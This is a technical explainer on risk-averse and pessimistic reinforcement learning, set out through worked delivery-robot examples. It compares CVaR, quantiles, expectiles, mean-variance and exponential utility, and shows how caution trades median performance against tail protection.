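# Conservatism in learned control: trading typical performance for protection against bad outcomes

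## Returns, value estimates and what conservative means

Conservatism in learned control is caution in a controller that has learned its behaviour from experience, such as the software that steers a robot or plans a spacecraft's manoeuvres. A conservative controller gives up some performance on ordinary runs to make its bad runs less bad. Designers achieve this by making bad results count for more than good ones, or by lowering the controller's predictions of how much reward its actions will bring. Conservatism is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions through trial and error or from records of earlier trials. Much of the topic's vocabulary comes from finance, where investors trade average gain against exposure to large losses.

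### A robot with two routes

In the standard setup, which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and then receives a reward, a number that scores that step. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and an episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Control engineers call the agent a controller and usually count costs instead of rewards, so a bad outcome is a low number in some papers and a high number in others.

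In this example, a delivery robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer. Its state is its position and what its sensors show, its actions are its moves, and each delivery is an episode. Every minute on the road earns a reward of −1, and a completed delivery earns +20. The route along the pavement always takes 12 minutes, for a total of 8. A short cut through a loading yard takes 5 minutes, for a total of 15, but on 5% of crossings a reversing lorry hits the robot in the fifth minute. The delivery then fails and the damage counts as −80, for a total of −85. The numbers are illustrative, but the problem is common. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), for example, uses a maze in which the shortest path crosses a cell with an uncertain reward, while a longer path avoids the cell but earns a slightly lower total on average.

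The return is the total reward collected in one episode. Under the yard policy, the return is random because the same robot making the same choices can collect 15 on one trip and −85 on another.

### Mean, median and lower tail

Classical reinforcement learning ranks policies by their mean return. The yard's mean is 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × (−85) = 10, which is higher than the pavement's 8, so a risk-neutral robot takes the yard.

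Other summaries of the same returns need the idea of a quantile. The quantile at level u is the lowest return that at least a fraction u of episodes fall at or below. The median is the quantile at 0.5 and the lower decile is the quantile at 0.1. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If q(u) is the quantile at level u, then

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

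To estimate it from 100 episodes at level 0.1, an evaluator sorts the returns and averages the worst ten. At level 1 CVaR is simply the mean, and smaller levels mean more caution. (Some authors label the tail by its complement, so that "CVaR 95" refers to the worst 5%.)

| Policy | Mean | Median | Lower decile | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Yard, damage of 80 | 10 | 15 | 15 | −35 |
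| Yard, damage of 140 | 7 | 15 | 15 | −65 |

With damage of 80, switching to the pavement lowers the robot's mean return by 2 and its median by 7, but raises the return on the worst tenth of trips by 43. With damage of 140, the switch raises the mean by 1, but still lowers the median by 7. The lower decile is higher for the yard in both cases, because the lorry strikes on fewer than one trip in ten and so does not affect the decile. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) makes the general point that value at risk, the financial name for such a quantile, does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are, and so can understate the danger when extreme losses are possible.

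*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a starker example, measured in costs. A policy incurs a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, its median is 0, and the average over its worst 10% of episodes is 100. The mean is well within a safety budget of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times that budget. Trained controllers show the same gap. On a simulated navigation task with this budget, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 19 for constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, and an average of 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

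### Value estimates

A robot at the yard gate has to choose before it knows the return. It relies on a value estimate, its learned prediction of the return that will follow an action in a given state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as performance in the long run. The robot compares its estimates for entering the yard and for taking the pavement, and chooses the action with the higher estimate.

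Learning adjusts these estimates one step at a time. After each action the robot adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the state it has just reached, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate).

Here η is the learning rate. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 1, η is 0.1, and the estimate for entering the yard is 8. The robot enters, receives a reward of −1 for the minute, and reaches a state with an estimate of 11. The reward plus the new state's estimate is 10, which is 2 more than the old estimate for entering, so that estimate rises by 0.1 × 2, to 8.2.

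If the lorry strikes in the fifth minute, the reward for that minute is −81 and the episode ends. An estimate of 14 for the last step then drops by a tenth of the 95-point difference, to 4.5. The estimate at the gate does not yet reflect the accident, because the robot updated it after the first minute, before the lorry struck. It falls only over later trips, as the lower figure passes back through the steps in between. Murphy calls this bootstrapping, because each estimate is updated from another. An error or deliberate reduction in one estimate therefore spreads to the decisions that lead to that step.

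An ordinary value estimate predicts only the mean return. In distributional reinforcement learning, the controller learns the whole distribution of returns (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) applies the method to a spacecraft choosing which satellite to inspect next. For each possible target, the network predicts a set of evenly spaced quantiles, from which the planner can compute a mean, a variance or a CVaR.

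### Chance and ignorance

The robot's owner may prefer the pavement for two different reasons. Suppose long records have established that a lorry hits the robot on 5% of crossings. Whether it hits the robot on any particular crossing is still a matter of chance. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data can't reduce it. A risk-averse owner responds by giving bad returns more weight than their probability when comparing policies.

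Suppose instead that the owner has records of only 20 crossings, all of them clean. Based on those records alone, the yard's return is 15 every time. But if the true accident rate were 5%, 20 clean crossings in a row would still occur with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the record is weak evidence of safety. A run of 200 would be much stronger evidence, since at that accident rate it would occur less than once in 20,000 attempts. The owner's uncertainty about the accident rate is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The response to it is pessimism, which means setting a value estimate below the best guess because data are scarce or the estimate may be wrong.

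*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes risk that learning can remove from risk that remains, in terms that suit robots. A fixed obstacle is dangerous only until the agent has learned where it is, but some actions can turn out badly however well the agent understands its environment.

Methods that guard against ignorance need not deal with chance. In what Rigter calls the robust approach, the designer lists the plausible models of the world and picks the policy with the best average return under the worst of them. If the accident rate could lie anywhere from 0 to 15%, the yard's worst-case average return is 0, so the robot takes the pavement. Within each model the method still uses only the average, so it is neutral towards chance. Rigter objects that this approach may sacrifice performance in the great majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. Risk-sensitive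 methods weigh outcomes by their likelihood instead, and can guard against ignorance as well if the designer assigns probabilities to the models. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), by Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, applies a single risk measure to both kinds of uncertainty.

The distinction matters most in practice in offline learning, where a controller learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, with no further trials. Pessimism features heavily in that field because the controller cannot check its value estimates by acting, as a robot that learns on the job could by crossing the yard again.

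### Where caution enters

A designer can put caution into the reward, the risk measure or the value estimate.

Changing the reward is the simplest option. If the designer raises the penalty for damage from 80 to 140, a robot that maximises only its mean return will choose the pavement, and existing algorithms work unchanged. Rigter is sceptical because reward functions are already hard to design, a careless penalty can produce irrational behaviour, and once the numbers no longer reflect how bad the outcomes really are, it is hard to say what the controller is optimising. A fair comparison with an ordinary controller also has to score both on the original reward.

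A risk measure changes how the controller summarises rewards without changing the rewards themselves. A robot that ranks routes by CVaR at level 0.1 takes the pavement, which scores 8, over the alternative, which scores −35. Abdin's planner scores each target by the mean of its predicted return minus a weight times the variance. In simulated missions with five satellites, risk-averse settings of that weight roughly halved the variance of the return and made mission losses less likely, but lowered the mean return.

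Variance is a questionable measure of danger, though, because it counts unexpectedly good returns as well as bad ones. Consider a route that returns 8 on half of all trips and 18 on the rest. It never does worse than the pavement, but its mean is 13 and its variance is 25. With a variance weight of 0.25, it scores 6.75, so the robot rejects it. Rigter objects more generally that improving every possible outcome can still worsen a mean-variance score.

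A designer can also make a controller cautious by lowering some of its value estimates, while still having it pick the action with the highest estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes conservative Q-learning, which does this during training by penalising high estimates for actions that are poorly represented in the data. A cruder method subtracts c/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of times the action appears in the records and c sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose c is 40. The pavement, with 10,000 recorded trips, drops from 8 to 7.6, and the yard, with its 20 clean crossings, drops from 15 to about 6.1, so the robot takes the pavement. After 1,600 crossings with accidents at the true rate, the yard's estimate is 10 − 1 = 9 and the robot goes back to it. A robot that ranks routes by CVaR would stay on the pavement however many crossings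 it had on record.

The same rule can be too conservative. With c at 1,000, even the well-travelled pavement scores −2, so a robot that can earn 0 by staying in the depot never leaves. Its mean, median and worst-case returns are all 0, compared with 8 for the pavement, so the extra caution lowers even the worst-case return it was meant to protect.

### What studies measure

Most studies of cautious controllers report the mean and some measure of the tail but not the median. Tetteh and Fleming report mean return, mean cost and CVaR as their main results. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), on planning with incomplete information, reports expected return and CVaR over 500 episodes, and *BCPPO* (2026), on a safety-constrained learning algorithm, plots mean reward against CVaR. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends reporting the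 mean with its uncertainty, plus worst-case and tail measures where safety is critical.

Such figures can show how much caution worsens average performance. In one test problem in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy with the best tail has a CVaR of 15.22 and a mean cost of 8.13, while the policy with the best mean has a CVaR of 15.47 and a mean cost of 6.01. Choosing the first policy over the second improves CVaR by under 2% but raises the mean cost by 35%. These figures don't show how the median cost changes.

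*One Risk to Rule Them All* and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) are exceptions. The first plots whole distributions of returns, and the second uses a quantile of the return as its learning objective, which at level 0.5 is the median. The interquartile mean, which Murphy recommends for comparing algorithms, averages the middle half of the scores from separate training runs. It is easily confused with a median return, but it doesn't measure the middle episode of any one controller.

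The omission matters because the usual argument for caution is about typical cases. Rigter's motivating example is a milder medical treatment that leaves most patients slightly worse off but spares a minority from serious harm, which means the median falls. When a paper reports that caution lowered "typical" performance, the evidence is often a fall in the mean, which already includes the benefit of avoiding disasters. Where disasters are rare and severe, performance in an ordinary run may have fallen much more than the mean did. It may have fallen even where the mean rose, as with the robot that keeps to the pavement when the penalty for a collision is 140.

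## Theory of unequal penalties: how they lower an estimate and change the choice

A value estimate is one number for a return that varies, so it is too high on some trips and too low on others. Ordinary learning penalizes both errors equally. If the designer penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, the best estimate falls. It generally falls most for actions whose returns vary a lot, and stays the same for actions whose returns are certain. The robot's choices can change only because the estimates fall by different amounts.

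Suppose the delivery robot has two new routes. Route A returns 10 on 90% of trips and −20 on the other 10%, for a mean of 7 and a median of 10. Route B returns 6 every time. The robot knows these probabilities exactly, so limited data doesn't affect its choice yet. A risk-neutral robot takes A because its mean return is higher.

### Absolute errors and quantiles

Before each trip the robot states an estimate v. Afterwards it pays a penalty of a for every unit by which v was too high, or b for every unit by which v was too low. If X is the return, E stands for the average and (y)⁺ means y when y is positive and 0 otherwise, the average penalty is

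a × E[(v − X)⁺] + b × E[(X − v)⁺].

Raising v slightly adds a per unit on trips that return less than v and saves b per unit on trips that return more. The robot therefore gains by raising v as long as a × P(X < v) is smaller than b × P(X > v). For a smooth distribution the two sides balance where

P(X ≤ v) = b/(a + b),

which makes the best estimate the quantile at level b/(a + b). Equal penalties give the median, and a nine-to-one penalty on overestimates gives the 0.1 quantile, or lower decile.

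Route A returns either 10 or −20, and a nine-to-one penalty corresponds to a quantile level of 0.1, which is exactly the probability of the lower return. For any estimate v from −20 to 10, the average penalty is 9 × 0.1 × (v + 20) + 0.9 × (10 − v) = 27, so all these estimates are equally good, and the usual convention is to take the lowest, −20. At eight to one the level is 0.11 and the best estimate is 10. At ten to one the level is 0.09 and the best estimate is −20. Since Route B scores 6 at every level, a robot that ranks routes by a quantile takes B only at level 0.1 or lower, and above that level it ignores the failures.

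A small change in the environment can cause the same jump. With the level fixed at 0.1, a rise in the failure rate from 9.9% to 10.1% drops A's score from 10 to −20. In *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) treat this abruptness as the central obstacle to learning a policy that maximises a quantile of total reward. Their upper bound on how much the learner loses while learning grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, and they leave open whether the bound can be improved.

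A learner can estimate the quantile at level u from experience with a simple rule. It raises its estimate by η × u after a return above the estimate and lowers it by η × (1 − u) after a return below, where η is the learning rate. At level 0.1, each step down is nine times as large as each step up, so the estimate settles where about one return in ten falls below it. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the level as an input and so learns every quantile at once (*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). To smooth the penalty, they square errors smaller than a threshold, so their estimates are not exact quantiles.

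### Squared errors and expectiles

Penalising squared errors unequally gives a different answer. Let the penalty be (1 − τ) × (v − X)² when the estimate is too high and τ × (X − v)² when it is too low. The best estimate is then the expectile at level τ, the value of v for which

τ × E[(X − v)⁺] = (1 − τ) × E[(v − X)⁺].

At τ = 0.5 this is the mean. A quantile depends only on how many trips fall short of it, while an expectile also depends on how far short they fall. For Route A the equation gives

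v = (11τ − 2)/(0.1 + 0.8τ).

At τ = 0.1, again a nine-to-one penalty, the estimate is −5, compared with −20 for the quantile. The estimate also falls smoothly, from 7 at τ = 0.5 toward −20 as τ approaches 0. It passes 6 at a τ of about 0.42, where overestimates are penalized only 1.4 times as heavily as underestimates. This mild asymmetry is enough to make the robot choose B because the two means are only one point apart.

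Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, connect this statistic to an economic theory of choice that Faruk Gul published in 1991. In Gul's theory, people judge the outcome of a gamble against what they thought the gamble was worth, and disappointments weigh more than pleasant surprises of the same size. Bellini and colleagues prove that the resulting valuation is an expectile. When there are only two outcomes, it is an ordinary average with an inflated chance of the bad one. If failure has probability p and r = (1 − τ)/τ is the penalty ratio, the failure counts as having probability

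p × r/(1 − p + p × r).

With p = 0.1 and r = 9 this is 50%, so A scores −5, halfway between 10 and −20.

### Unequal learning rates

A learner can arrive at an expectile without solving any equation. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the ordinary update rule so that bad surprises move the estimate further than good ones. If the error is the newly observed value minus the old estimate, their rule is

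new estimate = old estimate + η × (1 − κ) × error, when the error is positive;

new estimate = old estimate + η × (1 + κ) × error, when the error is negative.

Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary learning, values closer to 1 make the learner more cautious, and negative values make it seek risk. Suppose κ is 0.8, η is 0.1 and the robot's estimate for Route A starts at the mean, 7. A successful trip raises the estimate by 0.06 and a failure lowers it by 4.86. Since successes are nine times as common, the estimate at first falls by an average of about 0.43 per trip. It stops drifting at −5, where nine successes add 0.3 each and so offset the 2.7 lost in one failure.

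That is the expectile at level 0.1, and in general κ corresponds to τ = (1 − κ)/2. The robot switches to Route B once κ exceeds about 0.16. Bellini and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the expectile with probability one if the returns are bounded and drawn independently from a single distribution, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Psychologists fit the same rule to people's choices. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a higher learning rate for negative errors represents greater sensitivity to losses.

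The proof covers a single return drawn repeatedly. Neuneier and Mihatsch apply their rule at every step of a longer task. Each update then uses an estimate for a later step, which the rule has already lowered, so the caution can compound. They show that learning still converges, but more slowly as κ approaches 1. In the limit, the learner plans for the worst possible outcome. In their simulated stock market, an investor with κ at 0.9 bought shares in only five of the possible situations, and an investor who planned purely for the worst case never bought any, because the price could always fall.

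### Variance and exponential utility

Older methods start from the whole distribution. The mean-variance score is

E[X] − w × Var(X),

where the weight w sets the degree of caution. Route A has a variance of 81, so it scores 7 − 81w, and the robot switches to B when w exceeds 1/81, or about 0.012. At larger weights the earlier objection to variance applies: with w at 0.5, A scores −33.5, although the worst that can happen on it is −20.

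Exponential utility avoids that absurdity. Its score is

−(1/λ) × ln E[exp(−λX)],

with more caution at larger λ. The exponential grows steeply as returns get worse, so bad returns dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. The score is a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed return that the robot would accept in exchange for the uncertain one, and it always lies between the best and worst outcomes.

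For small λ, the score is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, and the match is exact when returns follow a bell curve. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) builds a learning rule on this property. The approximation puts the switch from Route A to B at a λ of about 0.025, but the exact figure is about 0.021 because the exponential responds to the lopsided shape of A's returns as well as their spread.

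Learning this score from experience is harder than computing it. With λ at 0.5, a success on Route A contributes exp(−5), or about 0.007, to the average, and a failure contributes exp(10), or about 22,000. An estimate from 100 trips therefore depends almost entirely on how many failed. Neuneier and Mihatsch objected that exponential utility requires policies that change over time even in discounted tasks with no end, and they saw no way to derive a matching rule for learning directly from experience. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) adds that the natural form of the equations usually violates the assumptions behind standard step-by-step learning, and offers a reformulation. Delétang and colleagues present a simple rule as a solution to the problem that Neuneier and Mihatsch raised. They also note that Neuneier and Mihatsch's own unequal learning rates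 produce cautious policies but have no formal correspondence to exponential utility.

### CVaR

CVaR at level α averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. On Route A the failures take up 0.1 of that fraction and successes fill the rest, so for α of 0.1 or more

CVaR(α) = (0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10)/α = 10 − 3/α.

Route A's score is 7 at α = 1, 6 at 0.75, −5 at 0.2 and −20 at 0.1 or below. The robot takes Route B whenever α is below 0.75. Averaging over the worst three quarters of trips, which may sound like very mild caution, is enough to cancel A's advantage.

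Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a second formula, which also works when returns take only a few separate values:

CVaR(α) = the maximum over v of v − (1/α) × E[(v − X)⁺].

The formula takes a target v and subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below it. On Route A with α = 0.2, the best target is 10 and the average shortfall is 0.1 × 30 = 3, which gives 10 − 5 × 3 = −5. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses the corresponding formula for costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

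Gagne and Dayan prefer CVaR to a quantile partly because quantiles can fail to reward diversification. Suppose that A's failure rate falls to 8% and that two robots run the route independently. Each robot's lower decile is 10, and the two add up to 20. But at least one robot fails on about 15% of days, so the pair's lower decile is −10. An owner who looks only at lower deciles would conclude that two independent robots are riskier together than apart. CVaR at 0.1 is −14 for each robot and about −12 for the pair, compared with −28 if the two always failed together.

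### From learned quantiles to a decision

A distributional learner can use any of these scores. Suppose a network has learned ten quantiles for Route A, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The first is −20 and the other nine are 10.

The mean of the ten values is 7, and the average of the lowest two is −5, which is CVaR at 0.2. For the mean-variance score, the learner also averages the squared distances from 7, which gives 81. For exponential utility, it averages exp(−λq) over the ten values q, takes the logarithm and divides by −λ. For the expectile at 0.1, it finds the number at which nine times the total shortfall equals the total excess. That number is −5, because the single failure falls short of it by 15 and the nine successes exceed it by a total of 135, which is nine times 15.

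A fixed list of levels can miss rare failures. If Route A failed on only 4% of trips, the lowest of the ten levels, 0.05, would lie above the failures, so all ten quantiles would be 10 and no score computed from them would show any risk. The network of Dabney and colleagues can return the quantile at any level, so for CVaR the learner draws levels at random between 0 and α and averages the resulting quantiles. Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws per decision. When outcomes are costs, the highest are the worst, so *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws levels between α and 1, and an α of 0.9 selects the worst tenth.

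*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* emphasises that such a system can be made more or less cautious without changing the network, by changing only which levels the learner samples when it decides. Tasks with several decisions need some care, because the learned returns depend on how the robot will act later. Dabney and colleagues therefore also use the cautious choice of action in the training updates.

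### What the switch costs, and why settings don't compare

Switching from A to B has the same effect whichever score is used to make the choice. The robot's mean return falls from 7 to 6 and its median from 10 to 6, while its 5th percentile rises from −20 to 6. On nine trips in ten it earns 4 less than it would have on A, and on the other it earns 26 more.

The settings that trigger the switch are very different, however, and so are the scores that A receives at any given setting.

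| Score | Robot takes B when the setting is | A's score at a setting of 0.1 | A's score at a setting of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile (level u) | 0.1 or lower | −20 | 10 |
| Expectile (level τ) | below about 0.42 | −5 | 7 |
| CVaR (level α) | below 0.75 | −20 | 4 |
| Mean minus variance (weight w) | above about 0.012 | −1.1 | −33.5 |
| Exponential utility (coefficient λ) | above about 0.021 | −0.7 | −15.4 |

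A setting of 0.5 is neutral for an expectile, moderately cautious for CVaR and extreme for exponential utility. For a quantile, it means maximising the median, which failures don't affect on these two routes. The thresholds for w and λ also depend on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, they shrink to a tenth, while the quantile, expectile and CVaR levels stay the same.

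No fixed table can convert CVaR settings into expectile settings, because the relation between them changes with the distribution of returns. On Route A, CVaR at 0.2 and the expectile at 0.1 both give −5. If the failure rate rose to 30%, CVaR at 0.2 would give −20 and the expectile at 0.1 would give about −13.8. Two studies that both report a "risk level of 0.1" may therefore have tested very different amounts of caution, so readers have to compare the controllers' returns.

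### CVaR as planning for the worst reweighting

CVaR has a second interpretation, in which caution about bad luck becomes caution about a faulty model. Imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities of the outcomes before the robot sets out. The opponent may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The lowest average return that the opponent can force is exactly CVaR at level α:

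CVaR(α) = the minimum of E[ξX] over all weights ξ between 0 and 1/α that average 1.

The opponent does best by raising the probability of the worst outcome to the limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. All better outcomes get probability zero. The remaining outcomes are the worst fraction α of the original distribution, so their average is the CVaR. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) writes the same procedure as a formula for sorted outcomes, where the worst ones get full weight and the next one gets whatever is left.

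At α = 0.2, the opponent can multiply a probability by at most five. It raises Route A's failure probability from 10% to 50%, which gives an average of −5. The robot that ranks routes by CVaR at 0.2 therefore behaves as if failure were 50% likely, even though its model contains the correct figure of 10%.

This view also explains two of the thresholds in the table. Route A is worth less than 6 once failure counts as more than 13.3% likely. CVaR reaches that point at α = 0.75, where the limit is a factor of 4/3, and the expectile reaches it at a τ of about 0.42. Bellini and colleagues show that an expectile below the mean is also a worst-case average, but with a different restriction on the opponent. The opponent can raise the odds of any event by a factor of up to (1 − τ)/τ but can't remove an outcome entirely, so good results always have some influence on the score. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement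 Learning* (2013) makes a related point about a wider family of learning rules, which apply a utility function to each prediction error. These rules have the same effect as changing both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

Chow and colleagues extended the result to tasks with many steps. Their opponent multiplies the probability of each move from one state to the next by some factor, and the product of these factors along any path may not exceed 1/α. With α at 0.2, the opponent could make one unlucky event five times as likely, or two successive ones about 2.2 times as likely each. A controller that minimises the CVaR of its total cost therefore has the best possible average cost under the worst model errors within that limit. Chow and colleagues contrast this with risk measures applied afresh at each step, under which the worst can happen every time.

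The equivalence protects a robot whose probabilities are wrong, but only for outcomes its model already contains, because multiplying a probability of zero by five still gives zero. If the robot's records of Route A happen to contain no failures, as with the 20 clean crossings of the loading yard, the route scores 10 on every measure in the table, at every setting. Guarding against this requires pessimism that depends on the amount of data.

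### When caution leaves the median alone

A cautious robot need not have a lower median. Suppose that a third route returns 11 on 95% of trips and −10 on the rest, and is better than Route A at every quantile. A robot that ranks routes by a quantile, an expectile, CVaR or exponential utility will then never rank A above it, at any setting. A risk-neutral robot will prefer the third route too, so caution does not reduce typical performance when the choice is between these two routes.

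When the cautious and risk-neutral choices differ, the cautious one cannot have a higher mean, because the risk-neutral choice already has the highest. Its median can be higher or lower. For example, a robot might have to choose between a sure return of 11 and a route that returns −20 on 10% of trips, 10 on 60% and 25 on 30%. A risk-neutral robot takes the uncertain route because its mean is higher, at 11.5. A robot that ranks routes by CVaR at 0.5 takes the sure return, which raises its median from 10 to 11 but gives up the 30% chance of a return of 25.

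An unequal penalty sometimes changes only the bad outcomes. Neuneier and Mihatsch simulated 10,000 runs of their stock-market investor from a starting point where a crash was likely, with κ at 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The cautious settings made losses less frequent, but the distribution of gains showed no significant difference.

A robot that maximizes CVaR can also lose median performance for no benefit, because CVaR depends only on outcomes in the tail. Suppose that a route returns 6 on 40% of trips and 12 on the other 60%. Its CVaR at 0.2 is 6, the same as Route B's, so a robot that compares only CVaR might take B, although the other route is never worse and has a median of 12. The expectile at 0.1 is 6 for Route B and about 6.9 for the other route. Rigter shows that several policies can also share the best possible CVaR in sequential problems, and provides an algorithm that picks the one with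 the highest mean.

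## Theory of reward asymmetry: when caution pays

A robot that cares only about its average return will still avoid a risky route if failures cost enough. Route A returned 10 on 90% of trips and −20 on the rest, and Route B returned 6 every time. Suppose that a failure on Route A costs L instead of 20. Its mean is then

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.1L,

which drops below 6 once L exceeds 30. Above that point caution costs nothing on average. With L at 130, for example, the robot earns 10 more per trip on Route B. Below it caution has a price, which is 1 per trip when L is 20 and 3 per trip when failures cost nothing. The median falls from 10 to 6 either way.

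### The break-even loss

Suppose that a risky action returns g when it succeeds and −L when it fails, that it fails with probability p, and that a safe action returns s. The two actions have the same mean when

L = ((1 − p) × g − s)/p.

The rule is simpler when measured from the safe action. A success gains G = g − s over playing safe, and a failure loses D = L + s. The risky action has the higher mean as long as

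D/G < (1 − p)/p,

where the right-hand side is the odds of success. On Route A the odds are nine to one. At the break-even loss of 30, a failure costs only three times what a success earns, which may not sound like much. But Route B already earns 6 of the 10, so a success gains 4 and a failure loses 36.

The break-even loss falls sharply as Route A's failure rate rises, from 390 if it fails on 1% of trips to 70 at 5%, 30 at 10% and 10 at 20%. If the owner can't tell whether the rate is 5% or 10%, they can't tell whether a loss of 50 justifies the safe route.

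A risk-averse robot switches to Route B at a smaller L. If it ranks routes by CVaR at level α, with α at 0.1 or more, it prefers Route B once L exceeds 40α − 10. This threshold is 22 at α = 0.8 and zero at α = 0.25, where the robot avoids Route A if failures carry any penalty. When L is between the threshold and 30, the robot gives up average return to protect the lower tail.

### When failure is permanent

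These sums treat each trip separately. Suppose instead that a failure on Route A destroys the robot, which would otherwise keep making deliveries, with a discount factor γ of 0.95 per trip. Taking Route B forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.95) = 120, so the deliveries after the current one are worth 0.95 × 120 = 114 today. A failure therefore loses 20 + 114 = 134, far above the break-even loss of 30. The robot takes Route B, as it would at any discount factor above 0.625, although it is risk-neutral and the penalty hasn't changed.

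Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, analyses a version in which the danger depends on how close the agent is to ruin. The agent has a stock S, such as money or fuel. A safe action changes the stock by a fixed amount s. A risky action adds w with probability 1 − p and removes l with probability p. Each step's reward is the change in the stock. If the stock reaches zero, the run ends in a catastrophe with a fixed value of zero or less.

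The agent is risk-neutral. Its best policy follows from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best available action:

V(S) = the larger of

s + γV(S + s), for the safe action, and

(1 − p) × [w + γV(S + w)] + p × [−l + γV(S − l)], for the risky action.

Chen first considers growing environments, where both actions increase the stock on average and the risky one increases it faster. In one example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and otherwise removes 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy still takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would cause it. Each safe step brings the agent closer to a stock large enough to survive a loss.

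In declining environments, both actions shrink the stock on average, but the safe one shrinks it more slowly. In Chen's example, the safe action removes 16, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 40% and otherwise removes 50, for an average loss of 18. In the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, the best policy is to take the risky action, because the safe one leads to immediate ruin. No policy can avoid ruin forever, but a win postpones it, and discounting reduces the penalty for later ruin.

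Chen solved the model for 495 configurations. The best policy was to play safe near the catastrophe in growing environments, and to gamble in the states nearest to it in all 69 declining ones. This resembles a pattern in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of human choice, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Chen argues only that the pattern can be optimal for an agent with no built-in dislike of losses, not that the model explains human behaviour.

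### How much the boundary matters

Chen measures loss sensitivity by comparing how much value the agent loses after a bad outcome with how much it gains after a good one:

loss sensitivity = [V(S) − V(S − l)]/[V(S + w) − V(S)].

In growing environments this ratio settles to a constant far from the catastrophe. The agent always gambles there, and the value of its position falls short of what it would be without any catastrophe. That shortfall shrinks by a constant factor z each time the stock grows by w. If r = l/w is the size of a loss relative to a win, z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

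γ × [(1 − p) × z + p × z^(−r)] = 1,

and the loss sensitivity settles at

(z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z).

When wins and losses are the same size, this simplifies to 1/z. With γ at 0.95 and a 65% chance of winning, z is about 0.467 and the loss sensitivity is 2.14. The catastrophe alone therefore makes a loss lower value by more than twice as much as an equal win raises it. If losses are 1.25 times as large as wins, the loss sensitivity rises only to 2.23. Across 343 growing environments, the formula's median error against the numerical solutions was 0.14%.

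To separate the effect of unequal payoffs from that of the boundary, Chen calculated how much of the loss sensitivity above 1 disappears when wins and losses are equal. The median share due to unequal payoffs was 4.6% when losses were 1.25 times as large as wins, and 13.9% when they were twice as large. The boundary contributed more in all 48 combinations tested. None of these had losses more than twice the size of wins, but the formula shows the boundary also contributing more in at least one case with a rarer, larger loss. With a 95% chance of winning, a loss ten times the win and γ at 0.95, loss sensitivity is about 26, compared with 20 for equal payoffs.

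However, a high loss sensitivity doesn't mean that the agent behaves cautiously. The ratio leaves out immediate rewards, and both of its differences shrink towards zero far from the catastrophe, where the agent takes the risky action whatever the ratio is. The agent is cautious only in states near the boundary, so its policy is better evidence than the ratio that irreversible failure can make an agent careful.

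An agent can also learn the policy without knowing the probabilities in advance. Chen trained a simple learner by trial and error for 500,000 episodes, and its value estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the growing environment and 1.00 in the declining one. But the model has only one stock and two actions, and the learner kept its estimates in a table. Larger controllers may not learn the effect as reliably, and some simulated tasks have no failure state from which to learn it.

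### Counting a loss twice

A designer can therefore count the same loss in the reward, in the value of lost future rewards and in the risk measure. Each penalty may be reasonable alone, but together they can make a controller too cautious.

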